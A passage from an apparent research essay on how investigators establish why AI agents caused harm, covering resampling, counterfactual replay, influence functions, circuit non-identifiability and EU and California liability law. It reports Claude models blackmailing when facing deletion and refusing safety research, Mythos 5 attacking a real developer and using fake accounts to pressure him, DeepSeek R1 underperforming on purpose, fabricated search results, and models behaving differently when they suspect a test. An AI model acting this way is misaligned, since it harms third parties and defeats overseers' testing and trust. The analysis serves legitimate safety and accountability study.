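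The essay lists ten cases in which a closer look at worrying behaviour produced a more innocent explanation. In several, the model had misread the situation. Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after researchers inserted defamatory material about Anthropic, its developer. It had mistaken the material for an attempt to manipulate it, which it had been trained to ignore. Other Claude models refused to help with some kinds of safety research, possibly because they mistook the requests for attempts to bypass their safeguards. DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test after reading a document about what would happen if it scored too well. It often interpreted the document as an instruction to do badly.

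In other cases, the instructions seem to have encouraged the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of runs of a staged scenario in which it faced deletion. The prompt included an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate was 18%. Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and broke that rule when the tool stopped working, but it followed the rule once the instructions covered that possibility. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its environment as a puzzle that needed an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences.

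Kimi K2 Thinking is also on the list for another task, in which it had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths. It often copied answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers required it to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They took this as a sign that the copying came from poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating.

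The essay's cases were chosen to show that innocent explanations exist, so they don't show how common such explanations are. "Innocent" is also a generous word for some of these explanations. For example, Anthropic attributed overly aggressive actions by its Claude Mythos Preview model to an overzealous drive to complete the user's task. This is less sinister than a plan to seize power, but a model that ignores risks to finish its work can still do serious harm.

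### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and in nine of 43 runs its actions affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to the software project of a developer with no connection to the test, then created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it.

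The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have attacked because it believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by editing what the model knew. On long tasks, the model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added evidence that the developer was a real person outside the test. They let the model continue while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be acceptable.

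After about four such additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with 16 additions, it still attacked in every observed run. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If the belief that the developer was simulated had caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. The corrections changed the model's answers but not its behaviour, so the explanation in its chain of thought was probably not the real one. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its wish to complete the task shaped how it saw the evidence. For example, it often inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid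 arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They note that Anthropic found a similar bias when it investigated four other break-ins by Claude models, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

This result also weakens one of the tests in the Kimi case. Kimi's answer in the third person showed that it could recognise the right course of action when asked. Mythos 5 could do that too, but its answers poorly predicted what it did while working. A model may know the right answer to a question without using that knowledge when it acts.

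The view that the cause lies in the situation also can't explain why models act differently in much the same situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs. Three other models did so in 0 to 13% of runs under similar conditions. Editing the situation shows what a particular model responds to, but not why it responds that way.

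### What 40% and 30% say about one run

Resampling measures how often an action occurs, but an investigator usually wants to know about the one occasion on which it caused harm. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 40% of runs when its text contains a certain cue and in 30% when it doesn't, and the investigator has run each version enough times to treat these figures as exact. The cue was present when the harm occurred, so the investigator wants to know the probability that the model would not have acted without it. Statisticians call this the probability of necessity, and it expresses the but-for test as a number.

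The two percentages don't determine the answer. Any run either has the cue or lacks it, so resampling never shows what the same random draw would have produced in the other condition. Imagine 100 equally likely draws and consider what the model would do on each one, with the cue and without it. These are three of the possibilities:

| How the two outcomes are related | Acts either way | Acts only with the cue | Acts only without the cue | Never acts | Probability of necessity |
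|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same draw, and the cue only ever makes action more likely | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 25% |
| Independent draws | 12 | 28 | 18 | 42 | 70% |
| Draws that favour action in one condition and inaction in the other | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100% |

In every row, the model acts on 40 draws with the cue and 30 without it. In the case we observed, the model acted with the cue present, so the draw was one of those 40. The probability of necessity is the share of those 40 on which it would not have acted without the cue. That share is 10 of 40 in the top row, 28 of 40 in the middle row, and all 40 in the bottom row.

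The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out the limits in 2000. Let $p_1$ be the rate with the cue and $p_0$ the rate without it. When the experimenter decides which runs contain the cue, the probability of necessity, $PN$, satisfies

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\right)\ \le\ PN\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

Only 30 draws lead to action without the cue, so at least 10 of the 40 must have depended on it, which sets the lower limit. The other 70 draws lead to no action without the cue, and all 40 could be among them, which sets the upper limit. The share of the 40 that depended on the cue is therefore between 25% and 100%. More runs would not narrow this range, because the investigator already knows both rates exactly. If the question were whether the cue was more likely than not to have been necessary, the answer would be no in the top row of the table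 and yes in the middle row.

Larger effects leave less doubt about what caused a single action. The blackmail rate was 86% with the sentence about goals and 18% without it. If we treat these figures as exact, the probability that the sentence was necessary in a given case of blackmail is between 79% and 95%. If the clearer shutdown instructions really reduced the rate to zero, the original wording was necessary every time a model disabled the mechanism. An investigator who finds an edit that eliminates an action entirely can therefore say something definite about a single run, but most edits only make the action rarer.

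### Replaying the random draw

With most events, nobody can find out how chance would have fallen under other conditions. With a model, an investigator sometimes can, because its random numbers usually come from a program. Déletang and colleagues make this explicit by writing an agent's action as

$$a_t = A(m_t,\omega)$$

Here $m_t$ is the agent's internal state and $\omega$ is the random seed, the number from which the software generates all its random numbers. Fixing the seed fixes the whole run. Their simulator can rewind a run, change one thing and let it continue with the same seed.

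In the refund example, when the agent had to name a tool, it gave the shipment lookup a probability of 0.58, the refund 0.34, and sending a message 0.08. One simple way to choose is to lay the three options along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the one where a random number falls. The lookup then runs from 0 to 0.58, the refund from 0.58 to 0.92, and the message from 0.92 to 1.

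Suppose that without the five-star note, the lookup would have had a probability of 0.70 and the refund 0.22. Random numbers from 0.70 to 0.92 would then have selected the refund. If the logged random number was 0.65, then without the note the agent would have looked up the shipment, so the note was necessary for the refund. If the number was 0.80, the agent would have issued the refund anyway.

Even without the number, knowing how the software chooses lets us calculate a single probability that the note made the difference. The refund happened, so the number must have been between 0.58 and 0.92. The note made the difference only if the number was below 0.70, and the probability of that is 0.12 divided by 0.34, or about 35%. From the two refund rates alone, we could only place this probability between 35% and 100%. A logged number would show whether the note made the difference.

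In counterfactual token generation, the investigator does the same for a whole text by changing the input and regenerating the text with the original random numbers. In one version, the software adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token its usual probability. The replay switches from the original token to another only if the edit has raised the other token's probability relative to the original's.

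However, two samplers can give every token the same probability and still produce different replays of a given run, so an investigator has to know which one the software used. The results also become harder to interpret as the text gets longer. Once a single word differs, the remaining random numbers apply to a different sentence, and an insignificant edit, such as an extra space, might turn a refund into a lookup. The replay would then show that the space was necessary on that run, which is true but doesn't help the shop. A replay is more informative alongside the overall rates, which would show that extra spaces make no difference in general.

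Sometimes the investigator can't replay the run, perhaps because the company has withdrawn the model. Déletang and colleagues considered an unknown agent that picked up a red reward in one room, and asked what it would have done if a gate to a different room had opened. They trained other agents to prefer red or green, and from this comparison group they estimated a 99% probability that the unknown agent would have picked red again. They warn that no experiment can check such an estimate, and that the question has no meaningful answer without a suitable comparison group. A new commercial model may have no closely related models to compare it with.

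### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Critics object that several motives could usually explain the same behaviour. Investigators can test only the motives they think of, and a model's motives may be unfamiliar. When Claude Opus 4.5 invented its search results, deception was the obvious suspicion, and few people would have thought to ask whether training against manipulation was the cause.

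*If we had a misalignment warning shot* replies by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. On this definition, Kimi is lazy if "it avoids effort" predicts what it does in a wide range of tasks, whatever is happening inside it. This makes claims about motives testable. It also means that investigators can't tell two motives apart if they predict the same behaviour in every situation tested, even if they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. An investigator who could look inside the network might still separate them, as with the two accounts of the refund.

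The definition also assumes the model is fairly consistent. The essay acknowledges that one circuit might drive an action while another represents the same action as wrong. The question of whether such a model "knew" it was doing wrong might have no clear answer.

Testing investigators on cases where someone already knows the truth could show how serious the problem is. The essay describes a rough version of this test, in which an agent has to repay a friend. One agent has secret instructions to send the money to an account whose name differs from the friend's by one letter. A second agent does its job, and the researchers then edit its records so that the wrong name appears throughout. Both agents appear to have sent the money to the same wrong account, but only the first did so deliberately, and a good method should show this.

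Investigators also depend on being able to read the model's reasoning. Many of the hypotheses in these cases, including Kimi's laziness and Mythos 5's "personas", came from the chain of thought. The essay argues that even a monitor that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about a model would not be enough, because investigators would still have to know what to ask. If future models reason in a form that people can't read, investigators will need another source of hypotheses. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they could not have understood the Mythos 5 incident without the model's chain of thought, although they had no way to verify it. They could reject the model's stated reason when their reruns contradicted it, but they had only indirect evidence for the reason they proposed instead.

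### When the model suspects a test

An edited situation is artificial, and models sometimes notice. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of suspicion. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks it would avoid in real life, so a test would exaggerate the danger. If it thinks someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test would understate the danger. Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. In one case in the essay, Gemini models recognised which misbehaviour a test was looking for and deliberately produced it.

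This problem underlies a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, which published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident on 23 October 2026 after sharing their findings. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to this improvement. AISI said it could not rule out that the newer models were being careful because they recognised a test.

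AISI used 100 simulated hacking challenges to count how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these later models were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs.

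The models' stated reasons appear to support Anthropic's explanation. When the newer Claude models held back from an attack, they mostly wrote that it would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. However, a model would give the newer models' reasons whether it had learned better values or believed it was being graded on its values.

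A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing it down, so looking only at runs in which a newer model never mentioned a test would not ensure that it was unaware. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the challenge was for, it answered that the purpose was to test alignment 45% of the time, although the question may have given it the idea.

The evidence so far fits either explanation, or a mixture of the two. A better experiment would keep the task the same but make it harder to recognise as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes test runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use, though the study still lists awareness of being tested among its limitations. If the newer Claude models also refrained from attacking under conditions like these, Anthropic's explanation would be much more convincing.

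## The case for placing responsibility outside the network

Anthropic and AISI could not settle why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they easily established who trained Mythos 5 and who ran the test with a working internet connection. People who place responsibility outside the network think that what matters is facts like who trained and ran a model. Even if an engineer proved that the refund came from a crude association between late parcels and refunds, the shop and the developer could still argue about the $140.

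Courts also decide who must pay for harm without knowing the internal process that led to it. In many places, the owner of a dog that bites someone is liable regardless of what happened in the dog's brain.

### Fault, defect, foreseeability and control

In negligence law, people are at fault if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI, sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". Evidence of fault comes mostly from ordinary paperwork. A court would want to know whether the garden furniture shop tested its agent, whether anyone had complained before, and why the shop set no limit on refunds.

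A defect is a shortcoming in a product, whether or not anyone was careless. Under strict liability, a company can therefore lose even if it took all reasonable care. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the claimant must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

Foreseeability limits how far responsibility extends, but courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. The limit may therefore not protect AI developers, even though they often can't predict what a model will do. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because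 burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. A shop that gives an agent a payment tool can likewise foresee that the agent will sometimes pay out wrongly, even if nobody could have predicted the effect of a five-star note.

Control concerns who could have prevented the harm. The shop controlled the refund tool and the file of notes, while the developer controlled the weights. Control can also continue after a sale, since a company that can update its software can still repair it.

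### Rules that depend on intent

Fraud, deliberate discrimination and most serious crimes require intent. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that such rules fail when a program that nobody can interpret makes the decisions. For example, US law forbids spoofing, which is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it, because fake orders mislead the market. Suppose a firm trains a program to make money, and the program learns to place and cancel orders in this pattern. The staff intended only to make a profit, and nobody can find an intention to cancel in the program. There may be nobody to hold liable under the rule, even though the market suffers the same harm as it would from a human spoofer.

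Bathaee thought tests of causation would fail too, since proximate cause often depends on what the defendant could foresee. He opposed strict liability for all AI and proposed a sliding scale. Where people supervise a program and can understand its decisions, courts would apply the usual tests of intent. As supervision or transparency declines, they would relax those tests and look harder at the decision to deploy the program.

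His argument about intent has held up better than his argument about causation, which is weaker because cases like *Hughes* don't require anyone to foresee the mechanism. Researchers can now trace how a model gets from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but that is far from identifying an intention to cancel an order. Courts can't observe a human trader's intention either, so they infer it from conduct. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, still counts criminal intent as an obstacle under Maltese law when an AI system caused the criminal act.

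Lawmakers can avoid the problem by asking about the company's state of mind instead of the model's. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to fines. Under Article 99, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, authorities must consider "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" by the operator, and the operator's degree of responsibility given the technical and organisational measures it took. They could assess both without examining the model's activations.

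### The revised Product Liability Directive

The most developed set of rules along these lines is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction fixed in May 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported in June that only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts. On 4 December, *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), from the Irish law firm Matheson, noted that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products too, but its consultation runs until January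 2027.

The definition of a product now includes software, except free and open-source software from outside any commercial activity. The refund would fall outside the directive because only natural persons can claim, so a shop that loses $140 has to rely on its contract or on national law. People can claim only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. A better example of a covered loss is a man who asks an agent to free up space on his laptop and finds that it has deleted fifteen years of family photographs.

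Under Article 7, the agent is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The man's lawyer could argue that people expect a program to request confirmation before it permanently deletes photographs. The defect would then be the missing confirmation step, and under the but-for test the court would decide whether the photographs would have survived if the program had included that step. The court could decide this without knowing why the model chose that folder.

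Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable, along with the maker of any defective component that the manufacturer integrated or allowed into the product. If a software company built the laptop agent on a rented model, the man could probably claim against both the company and the model's developer. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is also liable as a manufacturer. Fine-tuning might sometimes count as substantial modification, if it increases the risk and changes the product's purpose or performance in a way that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

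The man must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps him obtain evidence. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a file of several hundred billion weights.

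Second, the court must presume some things unless the defendant disproves them:

| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | The product was defective |
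| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row is meant for cases like this one. Article 10 refers to "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", and few products are more complex than a large language model. But the claimant still has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. How much this helps depends on the country. Some national courts normally require something close to certainty, so "likely" is a clearly lower standard. In Ireland, civil claimants need only show that their case is more probable than not, so the difference may be small. As with the cue that raised a model's rate of harmful action from 30% to 40%, resampling might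 show that a flaw made deletion more frequent without settling whether the flaw was necessary for this deletion. A court would have to decide whether that makes the causal link likely.

Under Article 11, a company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while the product remained under its control. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. Where it applies, progress in interpretability would make it harder to use, because a developer could hardly call a defect undiscoverable if an available tool would have revealed it. A company can normally also escape liability if the defect arose after release, but not if it came from software, software updates or a lack of safety updates that were still within the manufacturer's control.

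### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a companion law for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, its main provisions would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. That link is the hardest to prove when nobody can explain the system's output.

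The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, so national law still governs claims based on fault. If the shop sued the developer in a European court for careless training, it could not rely on the new directive's presumptions and would have to prove the link under national rules.

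### What counts as an explanation

A person who wants reasons rather than money may be able to use Article 86 of the AI Act. It applies when an organisation makes a decision about someone using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, education and access to essential services, but not those used in critical infrastructure. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations". The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

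The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended much of the Act in July 2026, including dates that affect Article 86, but did not change that article's wording. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

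The organisation that used the system has the duty to explain, but it often has no access to the weights. Article 86 does not require an account of the network's computation. Developers of high-risk systems do have to file technical documentation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether evidence about circuits, the groups of components said to carry out a behaviour, would be consistent enough to include in that documentation.

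In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation should contain under another law, the General Data Protection Regulation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment that she could not afford it. When she asked why, the credit company gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that she needed the mathematical formula, the values assigned to her and a list of other scores for comparison.

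The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company could not use the system's complexity as an excuse. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believed the full information contained trade secrets, it had to give that information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

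This ruling supports people who look for causes outside the network. The court held that a detailed description of every step, such as a complete record of every weight and activation, is not an explanation. It suggested a but-for test, which varies the input to see whether the action still occurs.

However, the words "actually applied" support the opposite conclusion. An explanation that is easy to understand but describes a different process would fail the test, much like the reassuring information the woman received. Someone has to check the simple explanation against the real process, and they cannot rely on the company's own account to do so.

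### California's AB 316

California addressed the narrower problem of companies blaming their AI systems. Air Canada had tried this after its chatbot made up a refund policy, calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case where such a defence had succeeded, but supporters of California's bill wanted to rule it out before anyone found a more persuasive version.

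California's AB 316 became law in October 2025 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to address this concern, and the final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The developer could therefore still argue that the shop's five-star note caused the refund, and offer reruns without the note as evidence, but it could not argue that the model decided for itself and that nobody is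 responsible.

Under AB 316, a plaintiff in California still has to prove every element of the claim, including carelessness where the claim requires it. The law creates no presumption like those in the European directive. It prevents a defendant from treating the model as the end of the causal chain, but it doesn't identify the person whose conduct led to the model's action.

### Tracing a cause back to training

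If the developer's conduct led to the action, the claimant may want to know which part of the model's training caused it. The direct test is to remove the suspect examples, retrain the model and see whether it still behaves the same way. Retraining a large model is too expensive to repeat for every suspicion. Training data attribution methods estimate the result without retraining.

The classic tool is the influence function, which comes from statistics. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Suppose a developer trained a model on $N$ examples and ended with weights $\hat\theta$. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, meaning how badly the model predicts it, and let $f(\theta)$ be the output in question, such as the log-probability of issuing the refund. The estimated effect of removing $z$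 is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta)\ \approx\ \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the weights the model would have had without $z$. The last factor, the gradient of the loss on $z$, captures how that example was pulling on the weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place. Its inverse turns the missing pull into a predicted movement of the weights. The gradient of $f$ then converts that movement into a change in the refund's log-probability.

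A model with one weight shows how this works. It is trained on ten records of late parcels, marked 1 if the shop gave a refund and 0 if it didn't, and four of them are refunds. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets the weight to the average, 0.4, and $H$ is 1. If $f$ is the weight itself, the formula predicts that removing one refund would change it by $(0.4-1)/10 = -0.06$. This is close to the true change of about $-0.067$, since the remaining nine records average 0.333. Adding the estimates for all four refunds gives $-0.24$ and predicts a weight of 0.16, but with no refunds left in the data, the weight would be 0. An investigator who suspects a whole category of training data, such as every example of generous customer service, faces this second kind of error.

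The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, which doesn't happen in practice with large networks. Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates often disagree with the results of retraining from scratch. The estimates better match the results of a different experiment, in which the developer starts from the finished model, reduces the importance of one example and trains a little further without letting the model change much. That experiment measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, but a court would more likely want to know what would have happened if the developer had left the example out from the beginning.

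The matrix $H$ is also far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion weights. One test looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passage the search found shared the phrase "continue existing" with the reply but was otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, it was a story about an AI struggling to survive.

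Grosse and colleagues also found that influence is usually spread over a great many passages, which weakens the case for blaming science fiction for that result. Removing any one passage might make no noticeable difference because so many others have a similar effect. Because of this overdetermination, a claimant who blamed one document would usually fail the but-for test, and would do better to blame the developer's choice of a whole body of text or a system of rewards.

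Researchers measure the accuracy of these methods by retraining a model on many random subsets of its data and comparing the results with the predictions. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested. In *MAGIC* (2025), Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom reported predictions that came close to matching the results of retraining for small image models and for language models during fine-tuning. Earlier methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with those results. Their method calculates each example's effect through every step of the training run, which takes more computation than the run itself and requires the developer to reproduce the run exactly, with the same data in the same order.

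A prediction about one exact run may still not answer the legal question. Training twice on the same data in a different order produces two different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the effect of removing data as a shift in the range of models that training could produce. This shift leaves the same doubt about a single model as resampling does about a single run.

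Nobody can retrain a leading model hundreds of times to check these predictions, so the evidence that they are accurate comes from smaller experiments. Reinforcement learning is even harder to analyze, because the model generates its own attempts during training, and removing one changes the attempts that come later. SC Media reported that after Anthropic's models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, the company examined its training environments and runs but found no definitive root cause. A claimant who obtained a disclosure order would be unlikely to find one either.

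### Why the cause still matters

People who favour looking inside the network, or varying the situation, reply that these rules still leave someone needing to find out why the agent acted as it did. Compensation pays the man for his photographs, but it doesn't stop the agent from deleting someone else's. A confirmation step may be enough if the model misread the folder's name. But if training taught the model to put freeing up space above everything else, it might phrase its confirmation requests so that people agree without thinking, and the developer would have to change the training.

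Deterrence also depends on holding the right party liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argues that the prospect of liability encourages companies to invest in testing and safety. Suppose agents built on one model issue 1,000 mistaken $140 refunds a year, and the developer could prevent half of them, worth $70,000, by spending $30,000 on better training. If courts always made the shops pay, the developer would save nothing by doing so. If courts always made the developer pay, the shops would have no reason to set a refund limit, which costs almost nothing. Contracts could shift some of the cost, but the companies would still need to know how much of the loss each could prevent.

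The European directive protects the injured person from much of this uncertainty. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the man can recover the full amount from any of them, and a company that pays can then pursue the others. Cause matters again in that second dispute, because a component maker escapes liability if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the manufacturer's instructions. The model's developer would therefore want to show that the software company's prompt told the agent to delete aggressively, while the software company would want to show that the model behaved the same way under a neutral prompt. They could test both claims by rerunning the agent. If the man's own careless instructions contributed to the damage, the court may reduce his compensation, and reruns with a clearer request could help show how much those instructions mattered.

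Both companies are better placed than the man to investigate, but only the developer has the weights and training records. The software company may have logs of the prompts and tool calls. The directive leaves claims between companies to national law and does not stop them from dividing the cost by contract in advance. The developer's terms of service may therefore determine who finally pays, whatever an investigation finds.

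## Does one action have one internal explanation?

Suppose the software company and the model's developer go to court over who should pay for the deleted photographs, and each hires an expert to examine the network. One expert reports that the deletion came from a few components in the late layers. The other uses the same tools with different settings and reports a large, diffuse set of components in the early layers. Each has run the model with only the components they identified working normally and has shown that it behaves much as before. It is possible that neither expert made a mistake, though the court would probably assume that one of them had. This would be a problem for people who look for the cause inside the network, because they usually talk as if there were only one explanation to find.

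### Identifiability

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence, judged by agreed standards, leaves only one candidate. Rates from resampling are often not enough to identify one, because they don't show what the same random draw would have produced under other conditions. An investigator can look up every number inside a network, but several explanations may still meet the agreed standards.

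Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a miniature example. Two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed six components. The network combines the components' outputs with "exclusive or", written $\oplus$, under which two equal values cancel out:

$$f=\underbrace{x_2}_{v_1}\oplus\underbrace{x_1}_{v_2}\oplus\underbrace{x_1}_{v_3}\oplus\underbrace{(x_1\oplus x_2)}_{v_4}\oplus\underbrace{(x_1\oplus x_2)}_{v_5}\oplus\underbrace{(x_2\oplus x_2)}_{v_6}=x_2$$

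The output always equals $x_2$. There are 64 ways to choose which of the six components to keep, and 16 of them reproduce the network's output on every input. Five of those 16 have no unnecessary components. One is $v_1$ alone, which copies $x_2$. The other four pair $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$, so that $x_1$ enters twice and cancels. Testing outputs can't distinguish between the five, even though copying one number and cancelling out another are different processes. In the full network all six components run at once, so it isn't clear what it would mean for the network to really use one of the five.

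Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that trained networks have the same problem. Their networks learned simple logical functions and were small enough that the researchers could list and check every candidate explanation. In one search, they looked for a circuit that reproduced the network's outputs, then worked out which algorithm it carried out. In the other, they started from a proposed algorithm and looked for a place in the network where the activations matched its steps, including when the researchers altered those activations.

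Both searches found more than one valid explanation. The first found several circuits that made no errors, each with several valid interpretations. For example, "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. The second search found several algorithms that passed the causal tests, and a single algorithm could match more than one part of the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls this result "overwhelming non-identifiability" and notes that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

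A language model might have fewer candidate explanations than these toy networks, because it handles far more varied inputs and each one could rule out some of them. But it also has more components to combine, which might allow more explanations.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Mahale measured how much the answer depends on the analyst, using GPT-2 small and a task called indirect object identification. The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers have studied this task more closely than almost any other.

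Someone looking for the circuit has to make several decisions that have little to do with the model. Mahale varied seven of them: how to score each connection's importance, how to neutralise the connections left out, which altered text to use for comparison, how to measure whether the circuit still works, how close a match to require, how to word the prompts, and which prompts to sample. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main analysis. One scoring method crashed every time, and the remaining options combined into 15,840 specifications, each of which a competent analyst could defend.

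In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required standard. Fixed rules turned the circuit from each of the other 7,561 into a short claim like those a company might put in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. Each claim described the circuit as lying mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or widely distributed.

Mahale then calculated the flip rate, which is the probability that two specifications picked at random lead to different claims. If $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that lead to claim $c$, the flip rate is

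$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

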